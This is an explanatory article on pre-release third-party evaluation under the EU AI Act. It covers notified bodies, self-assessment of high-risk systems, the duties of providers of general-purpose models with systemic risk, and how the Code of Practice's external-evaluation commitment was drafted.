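# Third-party evaluation of AI models before release under the EU AI Act, and the AI Office's enforcement role

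## What the AI Act regulates and who can check it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is a 2024 European Union law that sets rules for artificial intelligence on the EU market. Before a company releases certain kinds of AI, someone must examine them and document the result, and often the company does this itself. The Act also allows for third-party evaluation, meaning examination by an outsider, in its rules for products with sensitive uses, known as high-risk AI systems, and in its rules for the large general-purpose models on which companies build many of their products. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most high-risk systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

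Most AI products face no check under the Act. It bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. It also sets requirements for high-risk systems and obliges the makers of chatbots and deepfakes to disclose that AI is involved. Other AI systems are left unregulated. In its published answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission says these make up 85% of all AI systems, an estimate from when it was preparing the proposal.

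### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained set of numerical parameters that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the product built around the model. To become systems, models "require the addition of further components, such as for example a user interface", according to a recital that the European Commission quotes. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law.

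Suppose one company trains a large language model, and a software firm pays for access to it and builds a tool that ranks job candidates based on their applications. The firm adds a screen for recruiters, instructions about what to look for in a CV, and a connection to the employer's files. Under the Act, the company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the software firm is the provider of an AI system. Recruitment is among the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive applications, so the ranking tool is a high-risk system and the firm must meet the requirements for one.

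If a travel agency builds a holiday planner on the same model, the planner is not high-risk, and the agency has little more to do than tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which its provider offers it. Even in a sensitive area, that purpose has to match one of the specific uses in the annex. The duties on a model depend instead on what the model can do, regardless of who builds on it or why. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official web text of the Act's definitions, defines such a model by its "significant generality": it must perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fit into many different products.

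The distinction affects what a check can establish. A thorough examination of the ranking tool might reveal that it marks down older applicants, but it would not show whether the underlying model can help someone break into a power company's network. Tests of the model's hacking ability would not show how the tool treats older applicants.

JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*, a law firm's guide to the definitions, notes that the Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, but not other models in their own right. If the software firm had trained a small ranking model on past hiring decisions instead of renting a large one, the Act would cover that model only as part of the finished tool.

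The most capable models form a narrower class, called general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Systemic risks are those that could spread widely through everything built on the model. The European Commission gives chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control over the AI as examples in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Only providers of models in this class must evaluate them for systemic risk.

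The AI Act's legal term for release is "placing on the market", which means the first time a provider makes a model or system available in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* lists several ways to do this with a model, including a download, a software library, a physical copy or an application programming interface (API), through which customers' programs send requests to a model on the provider's own computers. A free open-source release can therefore count. The European Commission considers that purely internal use can also count if the company needs the model to serve customers in the EU or if the use affects the rights of people there.

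Developers train a model in stages, starting with a large pre-training run and continuing with smaller rounds of refinement, and they often sell the refined versions under new names. The European Commission treats all versions that the same provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model. A launch that newspapers report as a new model may therefore legally be another version of one already on the market.

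### The scheme of EU product law

The rules for high-risk systems follow a pattern that the EU has long used for toys, machines and medical devices. *The Blue Guide*, a Commission presentation on product rules (Deli-Vidács, 2024), traces how the pattern developed. Under the "Old Approach", legislators wrote very detailed requirements into the law. The "New Approach" of 1985 limited the law to essential requirements and moved the detail into harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standardisation organisations. For a toy, the law requires that small parts not choke a child, and a standard describes the test. A 2008 reform added a common framework for conformity assessment, accreditation (vetting those who do the assessing) and market surveillance.

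The essential requirements oblige the ranking tool's provider to manage risks, use data of suitable quality, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and make the tool accurate and secure. These requirements are broad, but a harmonised standard can specify details such as how varied the training data must be. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it meets the law.

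The next step is conformity assessment, in which the provider demonstrates before sale that the system meets the requirements. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark also found on household appliances, and registers the system in an EU database.

The provider can carry out the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control, as the maker of a ranking tool would. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, notes that among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, currently come within the scope of outside assessment bodies. These bodies also assess some AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

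After sale, public market surveillance authorities look for products that break the rules or turn out to be dangerous. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, obtain documents, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties, and anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to them. If the provider later changes the system in a way not foreseen in the original assessment, and the change affects the system's compliance or purpose, the provider may have to repeat the assessment.

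Conformity assessment depends on a product having a stated purpose that someone can test it against. General-purpose models have no such purpose, and the Act does not require conformity assessment for them. Their providers have separate duties, mainly to document the models and, for models with systemic risk, to evaluate them and reduce the risks.

### Three kinds of third-party assessor

The oldest kind of outside assessor is the notified body, an organisation that tests, inspects or certifies products. Each member state has a notifying authority, which vets candidates, designates those that qualify, and notifies the Commission and the other member states. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the notifying authority does not assess AI systems itself and that the notified body must be independent of both the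 system's provider and its operator. Each designation covers only particular types of AI system, so a body designated for medical devices cannot assess facial recognition under the same designation.

External evaluators assess models under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers models with systemic risk, not AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. No public authority designates these evaluators. The provider chooses and pays the evaluator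 and controls access to the model, which leaves the evaluator in a weaker position than a notified body. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The Commission can find them through an open call, keep a standing list, or go directly to the scientific panel, a group of 60 specialists who advise the AI Office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules, lists ties that the Commission must consider when it judges an expert's independence, though none of them automatically disqualifies the expert. They include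 shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with the provider in question, or with any other provider, over at least the preceding 12 months. If a testing company worked for a developer as an external evaluator in the spring, that contract would count against it in the autumn.

| Assessor | Who appoints it | What it examines | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | A member state designates it; the provider usually engages it for the particular job | High-risk AI systems, where the law calls for an outside assessment | Before |
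| External evaluator | The provider of the model | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Mainly before |
| Independent expert | The Commission | General-purpose models | Mainly after; no model needs this check in order to go on sale |

The consequences of a bad result also depend on the assessor. Where the law requires a notified body's certificate, a provider cannot lawfully sell the system without one. An external evaluator can only report what it found, and the provider decides whether to release the model. An independent expert reports to the Commission, which can use the findings as evidence against the provider.

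### Who supervises what

Marcelin describes enforcement of the Act as a hybrid, partly central and partly national. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems, including most high-risk ones. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

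The AI Office supervises some AI systems as well as models. The European Commission's *Article 75*, which contains the current rule, gives it exclusive charge of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, or on the model of another company in the same group. A national authority supervises the small firm's ranking tool, which runs on someone else's model. If the company that trained the model launched an identical tool, the AI Office would supervise it. The Office is also responsible for AI inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated under the Digital Services Act.

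National authorities remain responsible for some systems even when one company makes both the model and the system. These are mostly in fields with specialised supervisors: medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that EU institutions use.

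If a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment. It must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider pays the body directly. This could apply to a developer that built a facial recognition product on its own general-purpose model.

A national authority investigating the ranking tool may suspect that the fault lies in the underlying language model, over which it has no power. If it has made every appropriate effort to get the information it needs about the model and failed, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

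### No licence for models

The AI Act does not require a company to obtain a licence before releasing a general-purpose model, however capable. A company selling a new medicine in the EU, by contrast, must first obtain an authorisation, which the regulator can refuse. A company releasing a model must notify the Commission if the model meets the condition for systemic risk, and must carry out any evaluations the Act requires, but no official has to approve the results. Signing the Code of Practice does not amount to approval either. The European Parliament and Council state that such codes do not even confer the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does.

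Under its implementing regulation of 2026, the Commission can, as an urgent interim measure, prevent a model from being made available on the market. It must make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Unless the Commission issues such an order, the provider can go ahead without waiting for an answer.

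## 2021 to 2024: how the law separated high-risk systems from general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the Act's conformity assessment rules to existing product safety law and notes that lawmakers introduced the separate rules for general-purpose models only later in the negotiations. The high-risk rules therefore inherited notified bodies, certificates and audits, even though most providers never have to deal with them. The rules for general-purpose models included none of these.

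### Why most high-risk providers assess themselves

The Commission modelled its proposal on product laws under which a notified body often examines the more dangerous goods before sale. But it proposed self-assessment for most high-risk AI outside those laws. Its reasoning remains in *Recital 125* of the final Act, which describes assessment by notified bodies as important because high-risk systems are complex. But the recital limits such assessment, "at least in an initial phase", because of the current experience of professional certifiers and the different nature of the risks.

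In 2021, certifiers had established methods for testing products such as lift brakes, but hardly anyone had experience of certifying that exam-marking software treats pupils fairly. The memorandum accompanying the proposal said that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. The Commission counted on strong enforcement after sale to catch what the providers' own checks missed.

Critics objected within weeks. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, called for outside assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule because, they argued, nobody yet fully understood the risks. The Commission had concluded from much the same inexperience that outside assessment should not be the general rule.

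In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making would move to private standardisation bodies. The law's requirements are broad, so a provider that has to judge its own system will look for a standard to follow, and whoever writes that standard decides what is enough to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that providers' discretion and industry's part in writing standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human supervision. They also argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. That criticism would apply as much to a notified body's certificate as to a self-assessment, since both describe the system at one moment.

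The Commission's worry about capacity was serious, because a compulsory certificate keeps good products off the market if nobody can issue it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the slow establishment of national conformity assessment frameworks as one of the problems that made amendments necessary. But a lack of capacity is a reason only to delay compulsory certification, and it doesn't remove the conflict of interest in letting a firm decide whether the product it profits from selling is good enough.

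The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III by adopting a delegated act under Article 43(6). A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether enough notified bodies are available. The text in force since July 2026 contains no such extension.

### Internal control: a CV-screening tool

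Article 43 sorts high-risk systems by their place in the annexes. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In every area except biometrics, all providers use internal control. That procedure, set out in Annex VI, is only a few lines long in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act.

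To assess the tool that ranks job candidates by their applications, the software firm first checks that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, complies with Article 17 of the Act. It then examines the tool's technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the essential requirements. Finally, it checks that the way it developed the tool and its arrangements for monitoring the tool after sale are consistent with the documentation.

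Annex IV requires that documentation to describe where the training data came from, how the firm selected and labelled the data, and how accurate the tool is for the specific groups of people employers will use it on. The file must also contain test logs, and test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed. The firm chooses its own performance measures and explains why they are appropriate, and the law sets no maximum error rate.

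Suppose the tests show that the tool ranks applicants over 55 slightly lower than younger ones with similar careers. The firm must decide whether the difference comes from the data, whether it can be removed, and whether any remaining difference complies with the Act. No outsider has to review that decision before the tool goes on sale. The firm takes legal responsibility for the result by signing the declaration of conformity, which it must keep available to the authorities for ten years. An inspector who asks for the file can retrace the decision if the file is well kept, but until then outsiders can hardly tell whether the firm was careful.

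Providers also decide for themselves, at an earlier stage, whether a system listed in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk rules. It is exempt if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. The provider documents its assessment before release and registers the system in the EU database. Since the 2026 amendments, providers no longer have to summarise their grounds in the entry, although the national authority can ask for the full assessment.

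### Assessment by a notified body: facial recognition

The biometric uses in Annex III are emotion recognition, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and remote identification, which picks people out without their active involvement. The category excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

Whether a biometric system needs an outside assessor depends on technical standards. A provider that has applied harmonised standards covering the requirements may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. It has the same choice if it has applied common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when the standardisation organisations fail to deliver suitable standards. The provider must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has not fully applied the available standard, or if common specifications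 exist and it has not applied them. If the EU publishes a standard with a restriction, meaning that one part of it does not count as proof of compliance, the provider needs the notified body only for that part.

Suppose a company wants to sell stadium operators software that searches recorded video for faces in a reference database. The operators' country permits this use, and no harmonised standard is available. The company can apply to any notified body designated for remote biometric identification, in any member state, but it must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.

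Under Annex VII, the notified body first examines the quality management system and decides whether it meets Article 17. It then examines the software's technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as the assessment requires, it has full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary.

The notified body can also ask for more evidence. For example, if the company measured its error rates on daytime footage but most matches take place under floodlights, the notified body may require further tests at night. If the company's testing still falls short, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.

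A notified body may access the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient. It must make a reasoned request, and the access remains subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets. This restriction probably makes little difference for a face-matching product, because the software has one task and anyone with suitable footage can measure how often it matches the wrong person. It would be a greater handicap with a system that can do many things, where the assessor cannot try every input and might learn something from examining the model's internals.

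If the software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. If not, it must refuse and give detailed reasons, and the company can appeal. If the training data is at fault, the company must retrain the software before it applies again. The notified body tells its notifying authority and the other notified bodies about a refusal, so the company cannot take the same product to an assessor that is unaware of the refusal.

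A certificate for a system in Annex III lasts at most four years, and the notified body can extend it for up to four more after a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body audits the company periodically and may enter the premises where the company develops the software or run additional tests. If it finds that the software no longer complies, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the company corrects the problem in time.

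When the customer is a police force, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, a public authority examines the system instead, with the market surveillance authority acting as the notified body. For EU institutions, this is the European Data Protection Supervisor. Systems for law enforcement and border control also go into a non-public part of the EU database.

In exceptional cases, a system can enter use before anyone has finished assessing it. A market surveillance authority may authorise this for a limited period, for reasons such as public security or the protection of life, if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. In urgent cases, the police may start using the system and request authorisation during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results.

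The requirement for an outside check on biometric systems can therefore disappear without any change in the law. Once the EU cites a complete harmonised standard and the stadium company follows all of it, the company may assess the next version itself. No biometric provider has needed a certificate under the Act so far, because lawmakers postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

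### The sectoral route: an AI medical device

The third route is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Section A of Annex I lists these laws, which cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system qualifies if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside assessment of the product. Software that controls a lift's doors could be a safety component, since a failure might injure someone, but software that only makes the lift more convenient to use is not.

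A manufacturer of a program that marks suspected tumours on chest scans will usually need a notified body, because EU medical device law requires one for most software that informs a diagnosis. Under Article 43(3), as worded in the EU's 2026 regulation, the manufacturer follows the medical device procedure, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. A single notified body can thus examine the clinical evidence under medical device law and the training data, logging and human oversight under the AI Act.

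The most important powers from Annex VII also apply here. The notified body can inspect the data sets, demand or run further tests, and get access to the trained model under the same strict conditions. It also assesses the quality management system and audits it afterwards. Certificates for AI systems in Annex I products last up to five years. If the program also decided which emergency patients doctors should see first, it would fall under Annex III as well, where the usual procedure is internal control, but the medical device procedure would still apply.

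Medical device assessors start well ahead of facial recognition assessors because they already examine the product and know the manufacturer. The 2026 amendments also let qualified ones assess the AI requirements while they seek designation under the Act. But experience with clinical trials does not necessarily qualify them to judge machine learning. The Act tries to address this by requiring that the authority that designated the body has also checked it against some of the Act's own criteria.

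This route does not always require a notified body either. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery are in Section B of the annex, and the Act leaves their assessment to the laws of each sector.

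### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, the Act's term for an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or purpose. This applies even if only the existing customer uses the modified system.

When software continues to learn, changes to it do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them, and their effect on performance, in the technical documentation. Without this rule, the manufacturer of the tumour program might need a new certificate every time it retrained the program on new scans.

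The original assessment procedure determines who decides whether a change is substantial. A provider with a certificate under Annex VII must inform the notified body of any planned change that could affect compliance or purpose, and the notified body decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides for itself. For example, the firm with the CV-screening tool might replace its language model with a newer one from the same developer. The rankings could change even if the screen, instructions and purpose stayed the same. Unless it had planned for the replacement, the firm would have to test whether the new rankings still met the requirements, and nobody else would check its answer before customers received the update.

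### How general-purpose models entered the text

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Its high-risk rules depended on the use for which a provider offered a system, but a large language model can be used for recruitment, medicine and holiday planning even if its developer chose none of these uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for regulating the model as well. Training determines a model's capabilities, every system built on it inherits them, and inspecting any single application will not reveal them all.

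The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, a documentation service on EU affairs. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week earlier. The Council wanted to fit general-purpose AI into the existing scheme. If a general-purpose system might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, its provider would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, once the Commission had adapted them in a later measure. The provider would assess its own compliance through internal control. It could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

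This approach was weak because it still depended on how models were used. It would have dealt with the danger that a model might rank job applicants unfairly, for example, but would have done much less about dangers that don't arise from a use listed in Annex III, such as help with building a biological weapon.

The European Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 moved closer to regulating the model itself by proposing duties for providers of "foundation models", roughly the models that the final Act calls general-purpose. These duties would apply before release and regardless of the eventual use. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks by appropriate methods, such as "the involvement of independent experts". They would also have to assess the model's performance, safety and security by methods such as documented analysis, extensive testing and evaluation involving independent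 experts.

Of the two positions, Parliament's came closer to requiring third-party evaluation of models, but the words "such as" weakened it considerably. A provider could have argued that other methods were just as appropriate and used only its own staff. Still, a regulator could have cited an article, rather than a recital, when asking why a provider had used no outside evaluators.

The negotiations nearly broke down over general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the models' developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. On 9 December the negotiators reached a deal that kept binding duties but divided them into a light set for all general-purpose models and a heavier set for those with systemic risk. Providers could use codes of practice to help show compliance. The articles on providers' duties no longer mentioned independent experts.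 Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Official Journal published it on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

### Which models count: Articles 51 and 52

A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and later training counts toward that total.

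A common rule of thumb for language models shows what the figure means in practice:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters and keeping the same data raises the figure to about 1.8 × 10^25, and the presumption applies.

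Computation is a crude measure of danger, but it is convenient for legislators because a developer can calculate it from its own plans, and nobody has to agree first on how to test for dangerous abilities. However, better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, its data, its results in capability tests and its number of users. A model offered to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, which counts towards designation.

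A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 operations knows before training ends that it will meet the condition, so the Commission can hear of a model months before its release. The notification only has to include the information needed to show that the condition is met, such as the computation figures. It need not include capability test results, which may not exist yet.

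The provider can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must maintain an up-to-date public list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

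### What their providers must do: Articles 53 to 55

Some duties apply to all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The documentation must cover the testing process and the results of the provider's evaluation, but the provider must provide it only if the AI Office or a national authority asks.

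Article 53 also requires providers to inform the companies that build on their models. The firm with the CV-screening tool needs this information for its own conformity assessment. The information should let the firm understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the minimum list in Annex XII does not mention evaluation results, so a provider can supply everything on the list without telling the firm how the model performed in its developer's tests. Providers of free and open-source models need not supply either set of documents, unless the model has systemic risk.

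These duties also apply to a company that uses its model only in its own products. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and releases that system. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it releases a model. This affects the American and Chinese companies that develop most of the leading models. The provider must give the representative a written mandate to check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its obligations, including the duty to evaluate a model with systemic risk. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate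 and tell the AI Office why.

Formally, then, someone other than the developer checks compliance, but this representative acts on the provider's behalf, does not have to be independent of it, and needs no expertise in testing AI. It can verify that an evaluation report exists without being able to judge whether the evaluation was good.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, using standardised methods and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, often called red teaming, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful or get around its safeguards. Providers must also document these tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack.

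The article does not specify which dangerous abilities a provider must test for, what result would require it to hold the model back, or how much effort testers must put in. Effort matters a great deal in adversarial testing because a team that stops after a day may miss a weakness that a determined attacker would find in a month. The drafters left these details to codes of practice and, later, to harmonised standards. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

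Even so, the duty is unusual. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading developer of their own. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Their sample excludes the United States and China, where most leading developers are based.

### Recital 114 and outside testing

Article 55 does not require providers to let outsiders test their models. The main reference to outside testing is in Recital 114, under which providers should conduct adversarial testing "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A provider whose own employees do all the testing fits that wording, so the recital would not require outside testing even if it were binding. Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law, but they cannot create obligations that the articles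 do not contain.

Both recital 114 and Annex XI of the Act refer to external testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Annex XI, which is part of the binding text, requires a model's technical documentation to describe, "where applicable", the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing", so a provider has to document external testing only if it uses outside testers. *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, The Decoder's news report on the first draft of the Code of Practice, says that the Act does not provide for external audits of these models and that only recital 114 touches on the subject, which leaves out Annex XI.

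Recital 114 is also clearer than Article 55 about timing. It calls for a model to be evaluated "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Article 55 doesn't specify when the evaluation should take place, although it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Elsewhere, the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market. The most natural reading is that a provider must evaluate a model before releasing it, since the duties apply from release and an evaluation takes time. However, this reading is inferred from several provisions, and a provider could dispute how much of its earlier work the Act covers.

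Under Annex VII, a small company selling face-matching software may have to open its data to a notified body and wait for a certificate, while the developer of a general-purpose model that could help attackers break into a power grid has to do neither before release. The difference could be defended on practical grounds, because in 2023 there were few established tests for the dangers of such models and a certifier would have had no agreed standard to apply. But in 2021 the Commission had used the lack of expertise to justify only a temporary limit on outside assessment of high-risk systems, with a power to expand that assessment later. The Act contains no equivalent power to introduce certification for models, so a compulsory outside check before release would require new legislation. Lawmakers instead provided for a voluntary code, to which the drafters later added external evaluation,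 and gave the Commission the power to evaluate models itself.

### When the duties began

The rules for general-purpose models were added to the text last but took effect before the high-risk requirements. They have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission, which gained the power to fine providers of these models a year later. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

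Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to take the necessary steps to comply. A developer that first released a model in July 2025 therefore has about two years, while one that released a comparable model that September had to comply from the day of release. The Commission counts a developer's refined versions of a model as the same model, so a version released in 2026 might also have until August 2027 if the original was on the market before the 2025 cutoff.

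## September 2024 to August 2025: the Code of Practice brings in outside evaluators

Article 55 lets a provider evaluate its model using only its own staff, but providers that sign the Code of Practice's chapter on systemic risk agree to bring in external evaluators before release, with two exceptions. Most leading developers outside China have signed that chapter. The drafters changed the commitment to external evaluation in every version of the Code, mostly in response to disputes over when a provider could skip it.

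### What signing does

Until a harmonised standard is available, a provider can show that it meets its duties under the Act by relying on a code of practice that the authorities have found adequate. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that this code is adequate.

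The Commission tells providers that signing the Code means less administrative work and more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. If the AI Office asks whether a signatory's evaluations were good enough, the company can show that it followed the Code instead of defending its own method. Signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code.

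Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Office can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. Conversely, a signatory that released a model without the promised external evaluation would break its commitment, but not necessarily Article 55. It would then have to defend its evaluations on other grounds.

### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen independent experts selected by the Office wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk. Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops.

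The first draft of the Code of Practice was published on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first draft covered outside testing only briefly. The Decoder quotes its main clause, which committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The clause contained no exceptions and didn't define "sufficient".

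The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports in its drafters' notes that some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. All of them wanted to know what would make an assessor adequate. Providers argued that the field was too young for strict mandates and that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared that it would become a pre-approval regime in practice.

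The drafters relaxed the requirement in the second draft. A provider would need an outside assessor for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A developer whose new model was far better at hacking than its predecessors would have needed an assessor for cyber offence, but not necessarily for manipulation.

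To ease fears of pre-approval, the drafters pointed out that the assessor's results would go into the Model Report, which was due only at release. The provider could also reject the assessor's recommendations if it recorded its disagreement there. This version's weak point was that the provider first judged whether both conditions were met, including whether its own staff were expert enough.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reversed the default by requiring outside assessment of every systemic risk that the provider had identified, unless the model was similarly safe to one already on the market or was "safely derived" from an earlier model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought that the Code's safeguards had weakened considerably since the first draft, but it welcomed making it harder for providers to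 exclude themselves from outside assessment. Some technology industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome", according to *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

Stakeholder feedback also produced the exception for derived models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, commented on the draft in *EU AI Act* and praised the effort to avoid duplicate work on derived models. Because of continuing doubts about the supply of assessors, the drafters delayed the duty until 2 November 2025. They also let a provider turn down an assessor that would not agree to protect confidential information, even if this left the provider with no assessor.

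The German Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists papers that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economy ministry in February and April 2025. In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving outsiders "non-restrictive" access with enough time, engineering support and computing power. It argued that companies normally gave access only to selected assessors under strict conditions. Other stakeholders raised the same concern, and the third draft made clear that API access would be enough after release.

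In April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional. The Code would merely encourage it, and only if the model posed additional risk, the provider lacked in-house expertise, and a qualified assessor was available. In the second draft, either of the first two conditions had been enough. Requiring both would have excused any provider with in-house expertise from outside assessment, however dangerous its new model.

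Microsoft was right that Recital 114 leaves providers a choice between internal and external testing. The drafters read the recital's words "as appropriate" as letting them specify when external testing was needed. Because the Code is voluntary, the lack of a legal mandate is a weaker objection to it than it would be to a regulation. Microsoft also argued that expert assessors were few and their methods immature. This was a stronger argument, and the final text keeps an exception for providers that cannot find an expert assessor.

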